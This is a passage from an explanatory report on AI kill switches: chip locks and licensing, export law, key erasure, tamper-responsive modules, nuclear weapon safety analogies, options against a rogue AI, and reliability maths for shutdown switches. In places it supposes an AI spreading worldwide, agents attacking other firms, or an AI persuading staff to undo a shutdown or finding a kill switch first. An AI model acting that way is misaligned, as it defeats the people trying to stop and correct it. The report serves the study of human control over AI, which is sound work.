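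Petrie and three colleagues have also proposed a separate guarantee processor, in a design called FlexHEG (flexible hardware-enabled guarantee). According to Ansari, it would share a tamper-proof enclosure with the accelerator and monitor all instructions and data entering or leaving the accelerator. It could enforce more elaborate rules than a simple lock, such as a limit on the total computation used in a training run. If it detected an intrusion, it would wipe its secrets and might permanently disable the chip.

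| Design | Where the lock is | When it might be ready | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Firmware licensing | Security features already on the chip | Perhaps within a year | A single point of failure |
| Embedded blocks | Thousands of circuits across the chip | Only with a new generation of chips | One bad block can stop the chip, and no enclosure protects the blocks |
| FlexHEG | One processor in a sealed enclosure | Several years for high security | One processor controls everything, and it may slow the chip |

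Ansari finds the sealed enclosure easier to protect from attackers, because designers can concentrate their defences on one boundary, and prefers it for verifying international agreements. It is less clear which design handles accidental faults better. A single processor has fewer parts that can wrongly stop the chip than 10,000 blocks do, but it has no backup if it sticks in the on position.

All of these act on a whole chip. *Hardware Mechanisms to Dynamically Throttle AI Performance* (2026) argues that a complete shutdown is too drastic for many threats and disrupts other work on the same system. It favours hardware that normally runs at full speed and slows down gradually when necessary. It also points out that most proposals guard against people who should not have the chip, and pay less attention to dangerous models running on legitimately owned chips.

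### How far off the hardware is

Ansari's paper rates 20 mechanisms for governing AI through hardware on a scale from "currently deployable" to "near-term", "requires R&D" and "speculative". Off-switches embedded in chips and the remote disabling of chips are both rated "requires R&D", meaning they are technically plausible but lack working prototypes. Remote disabling is also rated "speculative" because of its politics. The ratings are based on published work, so a chipmaker could have more advanced work that it hasn't published.

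Ansari cites estimates that leading chip firms would need 18 months to four years to develop the locks, and that it would take another four years before enough of the chips were in use. If the firms had started in April 2026, when the paper came out, the locks would become widespread between late 2031 and early 2034. Firmware locks could come sooner, but only on chips with the right features.

Older chips would remain in use, and *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) warns that a significant fraction of the world's computing power would stay outside any such system during the transition. Petrie cites an estimate that the total computing power of Nvidia chips doubles every ten months. If that pace continued and every new chip had a lock, the unlocked share of computing power would fall to about 4 per cent in four years. But the old chips would all still be there until they broke or their owners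 scrapped them, and running a dangerous model takes far fewer chips than training one.

The locks would also have to survive attack by people who own the chips. Petrie mainly considers a secret project that has a billion dollars to spend and is trying to unlock at least 10,000 chips. Ansari thinks protection can be useful without being perfect. For companies and criminal groups, breaking the lock should cost more than complying. A state with specialised laboratories could probably defeat individual chips, but defeating thousands would be very expensive, and inspectors might find the evidence. Sabotage during design or manufacture is more worrying because it could affect a whole production run. Petrie would have auditors check the final design and take apart a sample of finished chips.

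### Nvidia's objection

Nvidia, the company whose cooperation matters most, says in *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware* that its chips have no kill switches and should not have them. It argues that a built-in switch would be "a gift to hackers and hostile actors" and a single point of failure in machines that people depend on. It compares the switch to a car dealer keeping a remote control for the customer's parking brake.

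Its historical example is the Clipper chip, which the U.S. National Security Agency introduced in 1993. The chip encrypted communications but gave the government access through key escrow, in which someone other than the user holds a copy of the key. Researchers found fundamental flaws in the chip, and the government's access made people trust the technology less.

The comparison with the Clipper chip is fair about trust but weaker about the technology. A stolen Clipper key could expose private messages. A thief who stole the authoriser's key in Petrie's design could sign unlimited licences, so the off-switch would no longer work, but he couldn't use the key to read anything on the chip or to turn off other people's chips.

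To cause a mass shutdown, an attacker would have to stop the licences by cutting off the authoriser or destroying its keys. Destroying every copy of the keys would disable the chips permanently. The thousands of blocks in each chip don't protect against this, because they all depend on the same authoriser. Nvidia is right that there is a single point of failure, but it is the authoriser, which is outside the chip.

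Petrie responds by proposing to split the authoriser's role among several independent parties, who would have to cooperate to sign a licence. Different batches of chips would have different keys, and encrypted backups of the keys would be kept in secure devices in several places. More backups would make the keys harder to destroy but easier to steal, while requiring more signers would make theft harder but outages more likely. If five organisations are each available 99 per cent of the time, independently of one another, all five are available only 95 per cent of the time, but at least three are available 99.999 per cent of the time. Requiring three of the five to sign would therefore be much better than requiring all five, provided that no more than two signers are expected to be dishonest.

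Separate batch keys limit the damage from both theft and loss, provided that the authoriser doesn't keep them all in one building.

In theory, this seems an adequate answer to Nvidia's worry about accidents and hackers. It doesn't answer the parking-brake complaint, which is about an authoriser using the switch as intended against a customer who disputes its right to do so. Petrie's paper leaves out how to decide on authorisation.

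### Chips sold abroad

Foreign buyers have more reason than most to worry about off-switches because someone else would hold the codes, whereas governments control the coded locks on their own nuclear weapons. Ansari expects many states to refuse to give a few chip-producing countries that much leverage. Requiring several governments to agree before anyone could disable a chip might help, but nobody has worked out such a scheme in detail.

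American lawmakers have moved away from an off-switch for exported chips. The *Chip Security Act*, as Representative Bill Huizenga introduced it in the U.S. House in May 2025, would have required exported AI chips to verify their location within 180 days of the bill becoming law. It would also have required the Commerce Department to study ways to "modify the functionality" of illicitly acquired chips. In *Congress Proposed Chip Security Act Threatens to Create New Cyber Vulnerabilities*, the Center for Cybersecurity Policy interpreted this as degrading the chips' performance or using a kill switch.

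The bill then became milder. In March 2026, the House Foreign Affairs Committee voted 42 to 0 for a version that required neither location tracking nor remote shutdown, according to ZDNet Korea's *칩 보안법, 美하원 외교위 통과...엔비디아·AMD에 '밀수방지' 의무화* (2026). A later text, the U.S. House of Representatives' *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* (2026), offers companies several ways to show that exported chips haven't been diverted, including inspections, sworn statements of where the chips are, and signals whose travel time to a trusted server limits how far away a chip can be.

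The amendment also says that nothing in it directs the Commerce Secretary to require a mechanism that hinders a chip's functionality, "such as a kill switch or geofencing mechanism". This clause limits what the government can demand under this law, but it wouldn't stop a chipmaker from adding a switch voluntarily. The Center for AI Safety's *The Chip Security Act*, which supports the bill, therefore overstates the clause when it says that the bill "explicitly forbids" kill switches.

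Even tracking has been contentious. In March 2026 the Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called the bill's requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". But Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) reports that, according to Representative Bill Foster, a cosponsor, Nvidia's representatives told him in technical discussions that of course they could track the chips. The representatives put nothing in writing, and Nvidia did not respond to requests for comment.

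On 30 November 2026 Nvidia took a partial step towards this. Martin (2026), in *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling*, reports that Nvidia will require neoclouds (companies that specialise in renting out AI computing) outside the United States to use its monitoring tool. The tool can only monitor chips. TecnoAndroid's *Nvidia Fleet Intelligence obbligatorio per i neocloud esteri* (2026) describes it as a program on the server that collects read-only data and sends it to Nvidia, and says the tool already covers more than 100,000 chips.

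In early December 2026, the Chip Security Act was close to becoming law but had not yet passed Congress. Eastland's *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia* cites unnamed sources who said congressional leaders had agreed to attach it to the annual defence bill with minimal changes. The final text was not yet public. If it keeps the wording of the June amendment, its requirements won't apply to chips inside the United States. For those chips, a company could then still satisfy the separate AI Kill Switch Act, if that passed, with a software-only switch.

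## Disabling or destroying hardware for good

A permanent kill switch would be irreversible, unlike an expired licence, where the chip works again as soon as the authoriser signs a new one. The switch could target the accelerators, the stored model weights, or the keys that decrypt the weights, and the choice greatly affects how long the switch takes to work and what survives.

### Chips, weights and keys

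Destroying the accelerators stops every model that runs on them, including harmless ones. Doing this by hand is slow, since ten people each destroying one accelerator a minute would need 24 hours to get through all 14,400 in the imagined data centre. The weights would still be on the storage drives afterwards.

Destroying the stored weights is quicker. A model with a trillion parameters, at two bytes each, fills 2 terabytes, which a drive that writes 2 gigabytes a second could overwrite in about 17 minutes. An ordinary delete command is much faster, but it often removes only the record of where the file is and leaves the data in place until something else overwrites it.

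Encryption keys are by far the smallest thing to destroy. If a company encrypts its weights, a server needs the key to turn the scrambled data on the drives back into a working model. A typical key is 256 bits (32 bytes), so a device can erase it in well under a second. Someone guessing the key would face about 10^77 possibilities.

| Target | What it stops | What survives at the site | The owner's way back |
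|---|---|---|---|
| Accelerators | Every model on those chips | The stored weights | Buy new chips |
| Stored weights | Loading that copy again | The chips, and any copy in memory | Restore a backup, or train the model again |
| Keys | Loading any file encrypted with them | The chips, the unreadable files, and any copy in memory | Restore a backup of the key, or train the model again |

### What erasing a key does not reach

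Cryptographic erase is an established technique that makes data unreadable by erasing its encryption key. *Guidelines for Media Sanitization* (Chandramouli and Hibbard, 2025), the U.S. government's guide to disposing of stored data, covers it. According to a summary by Cyber Compliance Watch, the guide has three grades of treatment. "Clear" overwrites the storage a user can reach and protects against casual retrieval, "purge" protects against a sophisticated laboratory, and "destroy" means shredding or burning the drive. The summary lists cryptographic erase as a form of purge, so a properly erased key protects data better than simple overwriting.

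The technique works only on files that depend on the erased key. Copies that are unencrypted or encrypted with a different key are unaffected. There may be many such copies, because models such as Claude and ChatGPT already run across several data centres, according to Vox.

It also does nothing to decrypted weights already in the accelerators' memory. If each of the agents' 100 racks in the imagined data centre held a complete copy of the model, all 100 copies would keep running.

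Staff would therefore have to cut the power to those racks as well, preferably first, since someone could save a running model to disk again. The power cut would empty the memory, and the erased key would stop the servers from reloading the model when power returned. Together the two steps might take a minute or two and leave the building undamaged. The hospital group would keep its patient records if the site had encrypted them with a different key. If one master key protected every tenant's data, the group would lose everything it hadn't backed up elsewhere.

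Backups of the key are harder to deal with. A company that has spent months training a model has good reason to keep a spare key, and if it does, erasing the one in the data centre is only a temporary measure. NIST (2025), the standards agency that publishes the guide, says the new edition clarifies when people may rely on keys that someone else manages. This matters for a kill switch because, if a cloud provider manages the keys, staff at the site may erase theirs without knowing whether another copy exists.

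The House bill might also make a spare key necessary, because it requires the weights to be preserved, and a file that nobody can decrypt is hardly preserved.

### Modules that erase their own secrets

Banks and certificate authorities often keep their most important cryptographic keys in a hardware security module, a sealed device that uses the keys internally and doesn't release them in readable form. The United States certifies these modules under FIPS 140, a standard with four levels. At the highest level, a module must detect a break-in attempt from any direction and immediately erase its unprotected keys, which engineers call a tamper response.

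In a common design, it works like this:

1. A mesh of very fine conductors surrounds the circuit board, and a small circuit continuously measures its electrical properties.
2. Drilling or cutting through the mesh breaks a conductor or makes two of them touch, which changes the measurement.
3. The circuit erases the master key from a memory chip that needs constant power to hold its contents.
4. The module's other keys, which it stores encrypted under the master key, become useless too.

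A backup battery powers the mesh and the memory, so a thief can't switch off the protection by unplugging the module. Other sensors detect unusual temperatures and voltages.

The design is fail-safe for secrecy because the module loses the key if the battery dies. The drawback for the owner is that the module occasionally self-destructs by mistake.

The main limitation of such a module as an AI kill switch is that it responds by itself only to physical tampering. The mesh detects a burglar or an invading army opening the box, but not an AI agent misusing a model whose weights the module has properly decrypted. To stop a misbehaving model, a person or monitoring system has to send the module a command to erase the key. Many modules accept such a command. The sealed enclosure in the FlexHEG design would rely on the same kind of tamper response.

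### Nuclear weapons that can be made useless

The designers of American nuclear weapons faced a similar problem decades ago. Soldiers might have to abandon a weapon to an enemy, and blowing it up would endanger everyone nearby. The designers added command disablement, which lets an authorised person trigger a mechanism that destroys some of the weapon's internal parts without an explosion. The details are secret, but the weapon would probably have to be rebuilt at the factory before anyone could use it again. In some models the command is a special code for the permissive action link, the coded lock that prevents unauthorised arming.

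Like erasing a key, command disablement has the advantage of destroying only a small part that the weapon can't work without. Chipmakers already build tiny fuses into chips and burn some of them at the factory to fix settings permanently, and a designer could add one to an accelerator that would disable it for good. Burning the fuses would be much faster than smashing the chips with a hammer, but if somebody burned them all by mistake, the owner would still need 14,400 new accelerators.

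Nuclear designers also had to plan for accidents in which nobody gives a command. If a bomber carrying a weapon crashes and burns, stray electricity from damaged wiring might reach the detonators. To prevent this, the designers enclosed the critical parts in a barrier against outside energy. The firing signal can pass through only at a strong link, a normally open switch that can withstand severe heat and impact. Inside the barrier they put a weak link, such as a capacitor that stops working at a certain temperature. The weapon can't detonate without this part, which fails under much less stress than the strong link.

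As the fire gets steadily hotter, the weak link fails first, and the weapon can no longer detonate as designed. The strong link may fail later and let electricity through, but by then there is nothing left for the electricity to fire. Because this order matters, the designers put the two links close together so that the same fire heats both.

The strong link closes only when it receives a particular pattern of signals. One type needs 24 events in the right order, each of which can take two forms, so a random sequence of that length has about a 1 in 17 million chance of matching. The pattern isn't secret, because it is meant to prevent accidents. The permissive action link keeps unauthorized people from using the weapon.

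A well-designed security module follows the same principle. The enclosure is the strong link and the memory holding the key is the weak one, so heat or drilling should destroy the key before breaching the enclosure. A data centre as a whole doesn't work like this. In a fire, the accelerators might fail while the weights on drives in the next room stay readable.

Nuclear designers could also let every doubtful case end in disablement, whereas a data centre has no equally clear safer state.

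### Destroying secrets by hand

People without a built-in way to destroy secret equipment quickly have had to use whatever was at hand. In January 1968 North Korean forces attacked and captured the USS Pueblo, an American intelligence ship. The crew burned papers, smashed equipment and threw material overboard, but there was too much to destroy, and the North Koreans took many secret documents and several cipher machines. On 1 April 2001 a Chinese fighter collided with an American EP-3 surveillance aircraft, which made an emergency landing on the island of Hainan. Its crew also tried to destroy the secret material on board but left some of it intact.

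Both crews were trained military personnel with strong reasons to finish the job. A data centre's night shift would have less training and far more hardware to destroy. If ten people had 30 minutes before an intruder reached them, and each destroyed one accelerator a minute, they would destroy 300 of the 14,400, or about 2 per cent. If they had a command to erase the encryption keys, one person could make the stored weights unreadable and spend the remaining time cutting power.

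### Chip-making machines in Taiwan

The best-known report of a remote switch for expensive computing-related hardware concerns chip-making machines. Bloomberg Law's *ASML, TSMC Can Disable Chip Machines If China Invades Taiwan* (2024) says that ASML, the Dutch manufacturer, and TSMC, the Taiwanese chipmaker, have ways to disable the world's most sophisticated chip-making machines if China invades Taiwan. A fuller version, South China Morning Post's *TSMC and ASML can remotely disable chip-making equipment*, says the remote shut-off applies to ASML's extreme ultraviolet machines, which print the smallest transistors. TSMC is their largest buyer.

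Both versions rely on unnamed people. Two of them said American officials had privately raised the danger of an invasion with the Dutch and Taiwanese governments. Two others said ASML had reassured Dutch officials that it could disable the machines remotely. ASML, TSMC and the Dutch trade ministry declined to comment. The report is reasonable evidence that ASML told Dutch officials it had such a switch, but not that anyone has shown the switch working in a factory under attack. It is also unclear from the report whether the shut-off would damage the machines or only lock them.

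Sending the command might be the hardest part. An invasion could cut Taiwan's communications before anyone in the Netherlands decided to act. Expiring licences, like those Petrie proposes for chips, would avoid this problem, but an earthquake that broke the connection for long enough would also stop the machines.

Disabling the machines would affect AI slowly, because it would reduce the supply of new accelerators while those already in data centres kept working. This might matter a great deal over several years, but it couldn't stop a dangerous model that was already running.

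### Sabotage as a substitute for a switch

*Superintelligence Strategy* goes further and considers how states might disable one another's AI projects. It describes a form of deterrence called mutual assured AI malfunction, by analogy with nuclear mutual assured destruction. A state that raced for dominance through AI would threaten its rivals' survival whether it controlled the result or lost control of it, so it should expect them to sabotage the project first. The paper claims that AI superpowers are already in this position, and it wants them to agree on what each step of escalation means:

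| Step | Examples |
|---|---|
| Espionage | Spying on developers' communications and facilities |
| Covert sabotage | Secretly degrading a training run, or making its chips fail more often |
| Overt sabotage | Cyberattacks on data centres or their power plants |
| Physical attack | Strikes on data centres or their power plants |
| Wider hostilities | Attacks on many data centres, or threats against things unrelated to AI |

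According to the paper, physical strikes are probably unnecessary because cyberattacks could do enough, and a state probably couldn't protect itself by moving its data centres underground. Burying a large data centre could take three to five times as long as building a normal one and cost several hundred billion dollars in total, and rivals could still use insiders or hackers.

Sabotage may well delay a project, but it makes a poor kill switch. A training run can usually resume from its last saved state, unless that was damaged too. According to the paper, training is unpredictable enough that many attacks could pass for ordinary bad luck. That would also make it hard for the attackers to know whether they had succeeded. Even a missile that destroyed every accelerator in a building would do less harm to a finished model with copies elsewhere than to one still in training.

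The proposed precautions are meant to protect bystanders. States would put large data centres far from cities, as they did with missile silos, and use inspections to tell dangerous projects from ordinary AI services. The imagined data centre would be a bad target because it holds hospital records and sits at the edge of a town. The paper also mentions "joint off-switches", which several states would presumably control together, as one way to make deterrence more stable. Such a switch would be much closer to a real kill switch, but the paper doesn't describe how it would work.

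### What would stop an AI that is everywhere

All of these methods depend on knowing where the hardware is. In the RAND study *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI*, Vermeer (2025) asks what the United States could do alone and at short notice if an AI had spread around the world and threatened a catastrophe. Vermeer examines a nuclear electromagnetic pulse, an internet shutdown, and specialised AI tools that would fight the rogue system, and finds none of the three reliable, though the analysis is preliminary.

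A nuclear weapon that explodes high above the atmosphere produces an electromagnetic pulse that can damage electronics on the ground. At its strongest, the pulse is about 50,000 volts per metre, which by a simple calculation could induce 500 volts in a conductor one centimetre long. Inside a windowless building with metal siding, the field would be ten times weaker and the induced voltage would be 50 volts. Many devices also have some protection against static electricity. Vermeer concludes that nobody can know how much damage a pulse would do without setting one off.

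The pulse from one explosion would exceed 75 per cent of its peak field strength over only about 100,000 square kilometres. Vermeer estimates that it would take 50 to 100 explosions to cover the contiguous United States at that strength, and about 150 to cover a tenth of the world's land.

The pulse might do more damage to the electricity grid than to the computers. Damaging the grid would be a poor way to stop data centres because they have backup power. Some of that equipment might fail too, but many households, and perhaps hospitals once their fuel ran out, could lose power before the AI did. Other nuclear powers might also mistake the explosions for the start of a war and retaliate. Vermeer's test is whether the attack would harm the AI more than it harmed people's ability to keep fighting it, and he thinks a pulse is unlikely to meet all the conditions for passing.

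Shutting down the internet would at best contain the AI, because every copy could keep running where it was. Vermeer considers disrupting the systems that direct traffic, disrupting those that translate website names into numerical addresses, and physically disconnecting cables. Disrupting name translation looks the most practical, because US-based organisations run nine of the 12 operations at the top of the naming system. However, local copies of the records would keep many addresses working for about a day, and a capable AI might not need names at all.

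Physical disconnection would be more thorough but much harder. Networks meet at more than 1,000 exchanges, and more than 600 undersea cables are active or planned. Disabling the 10 to 20 largest exchanges and some important groups of cables would probably stop or slow most traffic, though some would take other routes. It would also disrupt payments, public safety systems and industrial controls, and leave the people trying to coordinate a response without the internet.

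Vermeer thinks AI tools are more likely to work, but they're also the most speculative option. One kind would spread from machine to machine and use up the computing power a rogue AI needs. Another would find and delete that AI. A tool strong enough to defeat it might be hard to control afterwards.

Vermeer deliberately left switches in a single building out of his study, so it provides little evidence against them. Where specific targets are known, he expects options such as cutting power to a group of data centres to be better than a nuclear pulse.

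### Whether a switch should have a way back

The usual argument against an irreversible switch is that people will be too afraid to use it. Suppose staff at the imagined data centre suspect the agents of attacking other companies, and a real attack would do another $1 billion of damage. Cutting power to the agents' 100 racks would cost $1 million in lost work. Destroying the 7,200 accelerators in them, at an assumed $30,000 each, would cost $216 million. If either action would end the attack, cutting power is worth the cost once the chance of a real attack exceeds 0.1 per cent, while destruction is worth it only above about 22 per cent. Staff with only the destructive switch would wait for better evidence while any attack continued.

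One argument for disabling hardware permanently is that the wrong party could undo a reversible shutdown. An intruder might restore the power, a manager might give in to pressure from customers, or the AI might persuade somebody that the problem was fixed. Vermeer raises a related worry about the self-spreading tools. A built-in kill switch would let people stop them after the crisis, but the rogue AI might find and use it first.

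On the same figures, if the attack is certainly real, destroying the chips costs $215 million more than cutting the power. That is worth paying only if the chance of somebody wrongly switching the racks back on is above 21.5 per cent, and a few locks and guards should keep it well below that. If the damage at stake were $1 trillion, destroying the chips would be worthwhile once that chance exceeded about 0.02 per cent. Much of the disagreement about irreversible switches is therefore about how bad the emergency could get.

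The military and industrial examples also make destruction look easier than it would be for an AI company. The Pueblo's crew, soldiers abandoning a nuclear weapon and a chipmaker facing an invasion would all lose the equipment anyway, so they would give up little by destroying it. A company with a misbehaving model still owns its accelerators and can use them again the next day, so it would have much more reason to hesitate, unless somebody was about to seize the building.

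Some useful options fall between a switch that anyone can flip back and a ruined data centre. A company could erase the keys on site and keep the only backup in a distant vault, so that restoring the model would take days and require several people's agreement. In *Guillotine*, Mickens, Radway and Netravali (2025) propose escalating steps, from unplugging cables to damaging them to destroying the data centre. Three of seven administrators can tighten the restrictions, but five must agree to loosen them. This rule is sensible for unplugging a cable, because five people can correct a mistake by three, but three votes seem too few for destroying the building, which no later vote can undo.

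## How to calculate whether a switch will work

A switch may fail when people decide to use it, or activate when nobody has decided to use it. Designers of nuclear weapons have faced both problems for decades. The U.S. Department of Defense's *Nuclear Surety* gives the official requirement that a weapon must always detonate on its target when the president authorises it and must never detonate otherwise.

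### Always and never

Weaver explains in *One in a Million, Given the Accident* why the two halves of this "always/never" requirement conflict. Any part that engineers add to prevent an accidental detonation can itself break, and then the weapon won't detonate when the president wants to use it. In the late 1950s, engineers at Sandia, the laboratory where Weaver works, proposed an extra switch for missile warheads, and the Army objected that it would make the warheads less reliable.

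The "never" half has had numerical limits since 14 March 1968, when Carl Walske, who chaired the committee linking the military with the Atomic Energy Commission, sent the commission a memo. Ullrich (2017), in *Turning Point*, reproduces its limits for bombs:

| Situation | Highest permitted chance of an accidental nuclear detonation |
|---|---|
| Normal storage and operation, before the signal that prepares the bomb for arming | 1 in 1 billion over the bomb's lifetime |
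| An accident, such as a crash or a fire, before that signal | 1 in 1 million per accident |
| After that signal, if the detonation would endanger the aircraft | 1 in 1,000 |

The first two limits are still in force in almost the same form.

Weaver recounts that before the memo, different agencies' figures were hard to compare. Some gave the chance of a detonation once an accident had happened, while others included the chance of the accident itself. It was often unclear whether a figure covered one weapon or the whole arsenal, or one year or a lifetime. A claim that a kill switch is "99.9 per cent reliable" would be just as ambiguous. If each of the 100 breakers feeding the agents' racks in the imagined data centre opens 99.9 per cent of the time, and they fail independently, all 100 open only about 90 per cent of the time.

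Like a nuclear weapon, a kill switch must always work when the right person orders it and never otherwise. Weapon designers accept some loss of reliability because a dud is far better than an accidental nuclear explosion. Kill switch designers should usually accept some false triggers instead. If a switch cuts power to a few racks, a false trigger loses some work, while a failure on demand could let a serious attack continue. The case for accepting false triggers is weaker if a hospital depends on the same power supply, and the priorities may reverse if the switch destroys the hardware.

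### One switch, tested now and then

Feldgoise and colleagues compare AI kill switches to safety instrumented systems, the equipment that automatically shuts down a refinery or chemical plant when it detects danger. Engineers in that field have standard formulas for devices that sit idle until an emergency.

A breaker that has stayed closed for months may have jammed, and nobody will find out until they try to open it. Let λ (lambda) be the rate at which such undetected dangerous faults occur, and T the time between proof tests. Right after a successful test, the chance that the breaker is broken is zero. After a time *t* it is 1 − e^(−λ*t*), which is close to λ*t* as long as λ*t* is small. The chance therefore climbs in a nearly straight line from zero to λT, and then a test brings it back to zero. Its average over the whole interval is half the peak:

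average chance of failure on demand ≈ λT/2

If a switch develops a fault once every 50 years on average (λ = 0.02 a year), the average chance that it fails when needed is less than 0.1 per cent with monthly tests, 1 per cent with yearly tests and 5 per cent with tests every five years.

Lundteigen and Rausand, in *Calculation of PFD using RBD*, point out that the probability that a device will fail when needed is also the average share of time for which it is out of order. For a breaker with a one per cent probability of failure, that averages about three and a half days a year. Such a breaker might fail about once in 50 years and stay broken for six months on average, until the next test reveals the fault.

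The formula holds only if the test finds every dangerous fault and the repair leaves the device as good as new. Suppose the yearly test checks that the button sends its signal but not that the breaker opens, and so misses a fifth of the faults. Suppose also that the owner replaces the equipment every ten years. The faults the test can find add 0.8 per cent to the chance that the switch fails when needed, and the others, which build up for ten years, add 2 per cent. The total is 2.8 per cent, nearly three times the 1 per cent that the simple formula gives.

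The breaker is also only one part of the system. Lundteigen and Rausand divide a safety system into sensors that detect the danger, logic that decides what to do, and a final element that acts. The system fails if any of the three fails, so when their chances of failure are small, the system's chance of failure is roughly their sum. For an AI kill switch, the sensor might be the monitoring of the agents, and the night manager might make the decision. If monitoring misses 10 per cent of real emergencies, the manager can't be reached or wrongly decides to wait in 5 per cent, and the breaker fails in 1 per cent, the system fails in about 15 per cent of emergencies. A perfect breaker would lower this by less than one percentage point. Most proposals for AI kill switches concern the final element, which may well be the most reliable of the three.

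### Two switches, or three

How a second device helps depends on the wiring. If two breakers are installed one after the other on the same cable, either can cut the power. Engineers call this "one of two" because only one device has to act. If the rack has two parallel supplies with a breaker on each, both must open to cut the power, which is "two of two". In a "two of three" arrangement, the power goes off when any two of the three devices signal a shutdown.

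In a one-of-two arrangement with independent faults, the chance that both breakers are broken at time *t* is about (λ*t*)². The average over the test interval T is (λT)²/3, or 0.013 per cent with yearly tests, which is 75 times lower than for one breaker. Multiplying 1 per cent by 1 per cent gives a slightly lower figure, 0.01 per cent, because it ignores the fact that both breakers are most likely to be broken in the same weeks, just before the test. Testing one in January and the other in July would lower the average to about 0.008 per cent at no extra cost.

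The price is more false triggers, since either breaker can now cut the power by mistake. Ye (2020), in *Deriving Spurious Trip Rate Formulae*, gives the general rule: if any *M* devices are enough to stop the plant in an emergency, any *M* acting wrongly are enough to stop it without one. PTQ (2024), a magazine for the refining industry, works through an example with λ = 0.02 a year, yearly tests, and one false trigger per device per century:

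| Devices needed to act | Chance of failure on demand | False triggers |
|---|---|---|
| One of one | 1% | 1 in 100 years |
| One of two | 0.013% | 1 in 50 years |
| Two of two | 2% | 1 in 10,000 years |
| Two of three | 0.04% | About 1 in 3,000 years |

Two of three seems to combine the advantages of both, and plants often use it for sensors. Two of two is a poor choice for an emergency stop because it doubles the chance of failure. Yet stopping a large AI system can require something similar, because many switches must all work. To halt the agents completely, staff at the imagined data centre must open all 100 rack breakers. If each breaker independently has a 1 per cent chance of failing, the chance that all of them open is only 37 per cent. On average one rack keeps running, so staff need another breaker upstream of it, such as the one behind the hall's emergency power-off button.

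Industrial standards treat false triggers less seriously than an AI company would. Lundteigen and Rausand's *Spurious Operation and Spurious Trips* notes that IEC 61508, the main international standard, classes them as safe failures on the grounds that they leave the plant in its safe state. That reasoning is mostly right for a refinery, but not for a data centre that a hospital depends on.

### When one cause breaks everything

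The figures in the table are too optimistic because they leave out common-cause failures. Two breakers from the same factory may share a defect. The same technician may have wired both incorrectly, or both may receive their command from the same server.

The usual correction is to assume that some share of faults, called beta, hits all the devices at once. That share behaves like a single device that no amount of duplication can back up. With a beta of 10 per cent, the one-of-two formula becomes:

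(0.9 × λT)²/3 + 0.1 × λT/2 = 0.011% + 0.1% = about 0.11%

Common causes now account for 90 per cent of the total chance of failure. The second breaker makes failure nine times less likely, compared with the 75 times predicted by the simple formula. A third breaker of the same kind, with any one of the three enough to cut the power, would lower the chance of failure only from 0.11 to 0.10 per cent, and it would add another source of false triggers. If two of the three breakers are needed to cut the power, the chance of failure is 0.13 per cent instead of 0.04. Common causes also raise the rate of false triggers in this arrangement from about one in 3,000 years to about one in 1,000 years.

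The 10 per cent is an assumption, and in most cases nobody knows the true share for a particular installation. Even at 1 per cent, common causes would contribute over 40 per cent of the one-of-two total.

An accident in January 1961 shows that safeguards can be far from independent. A B-52 bomber broke apart over Goldsboro, North Carolina, and two nuclear bombs fell from it. According to Weaver, one of them had four safety mechanisms, and the breakup and fall damaged or activated three. The last, a simple low-voltage switch in the "safe" position, prevented a nuclear explosion. Multiplying the four mechanisms' individual failure probabilities would have underestimated the risk, because one accident put stress on all four in the same minute.

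The remedy is to make the safeguards different from each other, as in Petrie's chip design. Current American weapons use two kinds of strong link that respond to different signals. A data centre would do better with a remotely controlled breaker on each rack and a hand-operated one for the hall, from different makers and with separate wiring, than with two identical remote breakers.

Owners can also improve a single switch by making it report its own faults. *SIL Calculations and use of IEC 61508 6* (2024) sets out the standard's full formulas, which separate the faults a device detects from those that only a proof test reveals. If a breaker reports 90 per cent of its dangerous faults at once and staff repair them within a day, its chance of failure on demand falls from 1 per cent to about 0.105 per cent. That is as good as two ordinary breakers with a 10 per cent common-cause share, without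 the second breaker's false triggers. However, while a circuit can easily monitor a wire, it can't easily detect whether a breaker has jammed without moving the breaker.

### How many tests would prove it

The calculations so far have assumed a value for λ. Someone has to show that the real switch is as reliable as calculated, and the obvious way is to test it many times.

If a switch fails once in 1,000 attempts, the chance that it works *n* times in a row is 0.999^*n*, which falls to 5 per cent at about 3,000 attempts. So 3,000 trials without a failure allow an engineer to claim, with 95 per cent confidence, that the switch fails less than once in 1,000. More generally, *n* trials without a failure support a claim, at the same confidence, that the failure rate is below about 3/*n*. This approximation is called the rule of three. If the switch fails once during testing, the engineer needs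 about 4,700 trials in total to claim a failure rate below one in 1,000.

A small number of tests shows little about how reliable a switch is. *Physical AI* (2026), a work on robotics, gives the example of 20 successes in a row, which are still consistent with a failure rate of up to 14 per cent. A company that tested its kill switch once a year for 20 years without a failure could rule out only a failure rate higher than that.

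The same arithmetic applies to the safety record of nuclear weapons. Rowan's *A Perfect Record* notes that no nuclear warhead has ever detonated by accident, and Wolfgang's *The Enhanced Nuclear Detonation Safety Theme* (2012) counts 32 American nuclear weapon accidents. Even if all 32 had been equally severe tests, the lack of a nuclear detonation would rule out only a chance of detonation above 9 per cent per accident, which is far higher than one in a million. The accidents were also weaker tests than this assumes, because in several early ones the bomb's nuclear material wasn't inside it.

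It is impractical to test whether a safeguard fails no more than once in a million times. By the rule of three, that would take three million trials. Wolfgang thinks it would take tens or hundreds of thousands of parts, but says even that is far more than anyone would ever make for the weapons. The designers instead combine two safeguards that each fail no more than once in 1,000 times. By the rule of three, each needs only 3,000 trials, and the two probabilities multiply to one in a million. This takes far less testing, but it assumes that the safeguards are independent, and Goldsboro is a reason to be wary of that assumption. Weaver says that true independence gets harder to achieve as a design becomes more complex.

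Sandia's engineers therefore also studied how parts fail. In the late 1960s they began exposing components to fire and other extreme conditions, and found that circuit boards and switches meant to block electricity behaved unpredictably. They then developed the strong and weak links, which don't depend on predicting the details of an accident. Even so, one of the laboratory's safety officials wrote that the risks "cannot be zero and cannot ever be really known", according to a history that the National Security Archive (2022) obtained.

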